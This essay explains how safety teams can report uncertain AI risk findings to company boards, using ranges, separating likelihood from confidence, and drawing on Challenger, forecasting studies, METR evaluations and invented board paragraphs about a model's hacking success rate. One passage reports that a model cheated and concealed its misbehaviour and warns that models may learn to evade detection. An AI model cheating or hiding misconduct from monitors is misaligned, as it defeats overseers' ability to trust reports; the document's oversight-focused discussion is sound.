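Executives often resist giving a range because they fear it makes them look as if they don't know their business. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague verbal statements, so a writer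 who wants to keep the directors' trust should prefer "between 31% and 60%" to "there is some uncertainty about this figure".

These experiments recruited members of the public. Directors may respond differently because they can ask questions, hear from the same people every quarter and may have to answer for the decision. But business experience does not guarantee good judgement about ranges. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from finance chiefs over ten years. The ranges that the finance chiefs thought were 80% likely to contain the result did so only 36% of the time. The study covered forecasts people made, not reports they read, but it suggests that a former finance chief on a board may expect ranges to be narrower than they should be.

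A company can quickly check its wording before a paper goes to the board. The writer can give the paragraph to two people from outside the team, ask each to write down the probability they took from it, and compare their answers with the testers' figure. The same check would have shown Kent the problem with his wording in 1951.

### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Numbers alone do not prevent readers from confusing likelihood, which is how probable analysts think something is, with confidence, which is how good their grounds are for thinking so. The US intelligence rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, also forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence, because a reader cannot tell whether "moderate" in "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" refers to the chance of an attack or the quality of the evidence.

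A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. A tester might also give a 50% chance that a new model can get past human defenders, because nobody has tried it. A week of testing could move that estimate to 5% or 95%, so a board has a much stronger reason to pay for that week than if the estimate were as certain as the coin's.

When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it reported that it had seen no evidence of significant obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR added that its understanding had changed several times during the work, so it was "not confident" in that assessment. If a summary left out METR's lack of confidence, the board would read a tentative finding as a firm one.

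A report to directors also needs to separate how dangerous a model is from what it can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A director could easily take "low risk" to mean "below the threshold". Boards also need to know when the argument for a conclusion is poor, even if the conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and wording.

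### Estimates that shrink on the way up

Clear wording is little use if somebody changes the number before it reaches the board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing the shuttle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

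NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it were consistent with a true loss rate as high as 12%. The same calculation leaves a 10% success rate possible after 30 failed hacking attempts. To show from experience alone that the loss rate was as low as 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was much closer to the engineers' estimate than to 1 in 100,000.

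Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. A board does not need to decide which explanation applies to its own executives, because the remedy is the same. The board paper should print the testers' estimate, in their own words, beside whatever the executives conclude from it. If the two differ by a large factor, the directors can ask why.

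The writer should also send the final text to the people who ran the tests and ask whether they would sign it. In the invented case, the colleague with the better harness could then have pointed out the original omission.

### One result written three ways

The directors of the invented company could receive any of the following paragraphs. All three describe the same events. The reassuring version might read:

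> Before release, we assessed the model as below the High level for cyberattacks. In our tests it failed to break into a defended network 90% of the time. An outside researcher has reported a higher success rate with custom software, and the safety team is following this up. We have limited some requests as a precaution. We have no evidence of misuse.

An executive could defend each of these sentences, but a busy director would reasonably read them and move on to the next item. The old assessment comes first, as though it were still sound, and the 90% comes from a weaker harness than the one that matters. The researcher's result appears without its number. "Following this up" leaves out that the company's own testers have already repeated the result. "No evidence of misuse" sounds like a finding, but nobody has described how hard the company looked.

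The alarming version might read:

> Our model can now break into defended corporate networks nearly half the time, more than four times the rate we found before release. We do not know how much worse it could get. Criminals may already be using it, and we cannot rule out attacks on hospitals or power grids. The board must act immediately.

This paragraph contains the important number, but "now" suggests that the model has changed, when only the harness has. The model broke into a practice network, and no one has tested it on a real company's network. "May" and "cannot rule out" give no probabilities, so the directors can't tell whether hospitals are a serious worry or something the writer imagined. The writer demands immediate action without saying what the board should do. A frightened board might withdraw the model from everyone, including customers who use it for defence, or discount everything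 the safety team writes afterwards.

The calibrated version is longer:

> We ask the board to confirm that the company should treat the model as High for cyberattacks and keep hacking requests limited to vetted customers. The best result so far is 18 successes in 40 attempts (45%) against a practice network with automatic defences. The model worked alone, using an outside researcher's software, and our testers have repeated the result. Allowing for luck, the true rate under those conditions is between about 31% and 60%. Before release we got 10% with our own software and forecast that outsiders would reach 5% to 25%. We have not trained the model further for hacking, given it more than four hours per attempt or tested it against human defenders. We think it likely (55% to 80%) that a skilled outsider will get above 60% within six months. We have low confidence in that forecast because our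 last one was too low and we have no results from longer attempts. If the model gets past human defenders, we will recommend switching off hacking help for all customers. If it fails all of 60 attempts against them, we will recommend reviewing the High rating.

The decision comes first because a director who stops reading after one sentence will then know what the company wants and can ask why.

The writer chose the best result rather than an average because testers are trying to find out what the model can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) makes the same choice, treating the highest level of danger that any test detected as a lower bound on the true level. In its mathematical model, the chance that a company misses a threshold the AI has already passed depends on how well the tests cover the range between that threshold and the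 AI's true ability. If the expected number of detections in that range is two, the chance of getting none is e⁻², or about 14%. If the expected number is one half, the chance is about 61%. A board therefore needs to know which tests nobody ran, and the sentence about extra training, longer attempts and human defenders provides that information.

The writer states the conditions so that directors do not picture a bank. The conditions take about 20 words and account for almost all of the difference between the reassuring figure and the alarming one. The interval from 31% to 60% covers only chance, so the writer limits it to "those conditions" and gives a separate forecast of what outsiders might achieve.

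The admission that the earlier forecast failed is one of the most useful parts, because it helps the directors judge how much weight to give the new forecast. It is also the part that executives would most like to delete. The word "likely" has its probability range beside it, and the statement about confidence has its own sentence, with reasons.

Finally, the directors learn which findings would change the advice, toward either tighter or looser rules. Sixty failures in a row against human defenders would be a good reason to reconsider it. If a company can name only findings that would change the rules in one direction, it has probably made up its mind already.

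The paragraph is nearly 200 words long, and someone will want to shorten it. The forecast can move to an appendix if necessary, since the directors can make this decision without it. The conditions and the list of what nobody tried should stay, although they sound like excuses and editors usually cut them first.

### Warnings that lose force and silence that passes for safety

Most safety staff worry more about the reassuring paragraph, and most executives about the alarming one. Both worries have evidence behind them.

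Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with many false warnings and areas with few. They estimated that a tornado kills between 12% and 29% more people where the false alarm rate is one standard deviation higher, probably because people who have sheltered for nothing several times stop sheltering. A board that has heard "this model could be dangerous" about six models in a row, without seeing any harm, may likewise ignore the seventh warning.

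Adding probabilities to warnings can also help people act on them. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

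Probabilities help partly because they make it easier for directors to accept a warning that does not come true. If a safety team gives each of two independent events a 30% chance and neither happens, both estimates may still have been right, since that outcome would occur 49% of the time. A team that wrote only "could" cannot make this argument. Probabilities also stop writers from repeating warnings that are always true. Any model may be more capable than its tests suggest, so a board learns nothing from reading that every quarter, but it does learn something when the team's estimate of the chance that a model has crossed a threshold rises from 10% to 40%.

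The absence of an accident can also mislead directors. Before Challenger, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights that landed safely. Feynman found that officials treated those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable, even though the seals were not designed to erode. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

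METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such problems. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Directors who saw a chart of falling incidents would naturally take it as progress. The writer has to add how many planted incidents the monitors caught over the same period, or the directors cannot tell improvement from concealment.

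The phrase "we found no evidence" should always come with a description of the search. "We found no evidence of misuse" might mean that investigators read 5,000 suspicious conversations or that nobody looked. If the company did not test for an ability this quarter, the board paper should keep the heading and include a note that nobody ran a test, because directors could take a missing heading to mean there is no problem.

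Each failure can also lead to the other. A team that was embarrassed by a false alarm will tend to keep quiet next time, and a team that missed something will warn about everything. The committee can discourage both by including warnings in its record of the team's forecasts, and by treating a warning that did not come true as an ordinary result as long as the overall record is sound.

### Whether a range lets directors pick the end they like

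A sceptical chair might object that a range encourages wishful thinking. Directors who want to launch will look at the low end and nervous directors at the high end, whereas with a single number they would at least discuss the same thing.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people saw numerical ranges without being told which values were more probable. They tended to assume whichever answer suited their motives and worldview. Being good with numbers did not remove the effect.

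Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that progress was running at close to double the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

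The threshold lies inside both ranges. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic's directors could read the full version, though METR warned that much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

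The objection describes a real weakness, but a single number would not fix it, because somebody still has to choose the number. METR could have published 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or over 270, and either choice would have been made before any director saw the result. In the Anthropic case, directors who saw only "1.9 times" would have taken it to mean "below the threshold", although the evidence fitted a rate of 2.5 times almost as well as it fitted 1.6. If directors see the range, they can at least tell that they are making a choice.

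Explaining the range helps. In Dieckmann and colleagues' studies, wishful readings weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. In the invented case, the writer gives both the interval and a best estimate of 45%, and could add that values near 45% fit the result much better than values near 31% or 60%.

The board is better protected if it decides, before anyone has seen a score, which end of the range governs which decision. A reasonable rule is to require safeguards if the top of the range passes the threshold, and to believe claims about a model's usefulness, for example in defending networks, only if the bottom of the range supports them. OpenAI followed the first half of such a rule in practice with Astra in August, when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level instead of waiting the 25 days until it was convinced.

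Acting on the top of the range will sometimes mean requiring safeguards for a harmless model. In the invented case, this rule would have required them after the first test, when the measured rate was below the threshold but the top of the range was above it. The company could fairly object that the safeguards were required only because its sample was small, but it could narrow the range by making more attempts.

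That would let the company escape the safeguards by repeating a weak test. The rule should therefore let the company rely on a narrower interval only if its testers have also tried at least one other harness and reported the result. In this case the other harness would have given 45%, and the safeguards would have stayed.

Even with a rule, directors will argue about results close to the threshold. The minutes should record which figure they relied on and why. When the next test results arrive, the committee can check whether the directors have been favouring one end of the range, and whether that end supported launching on schedule.
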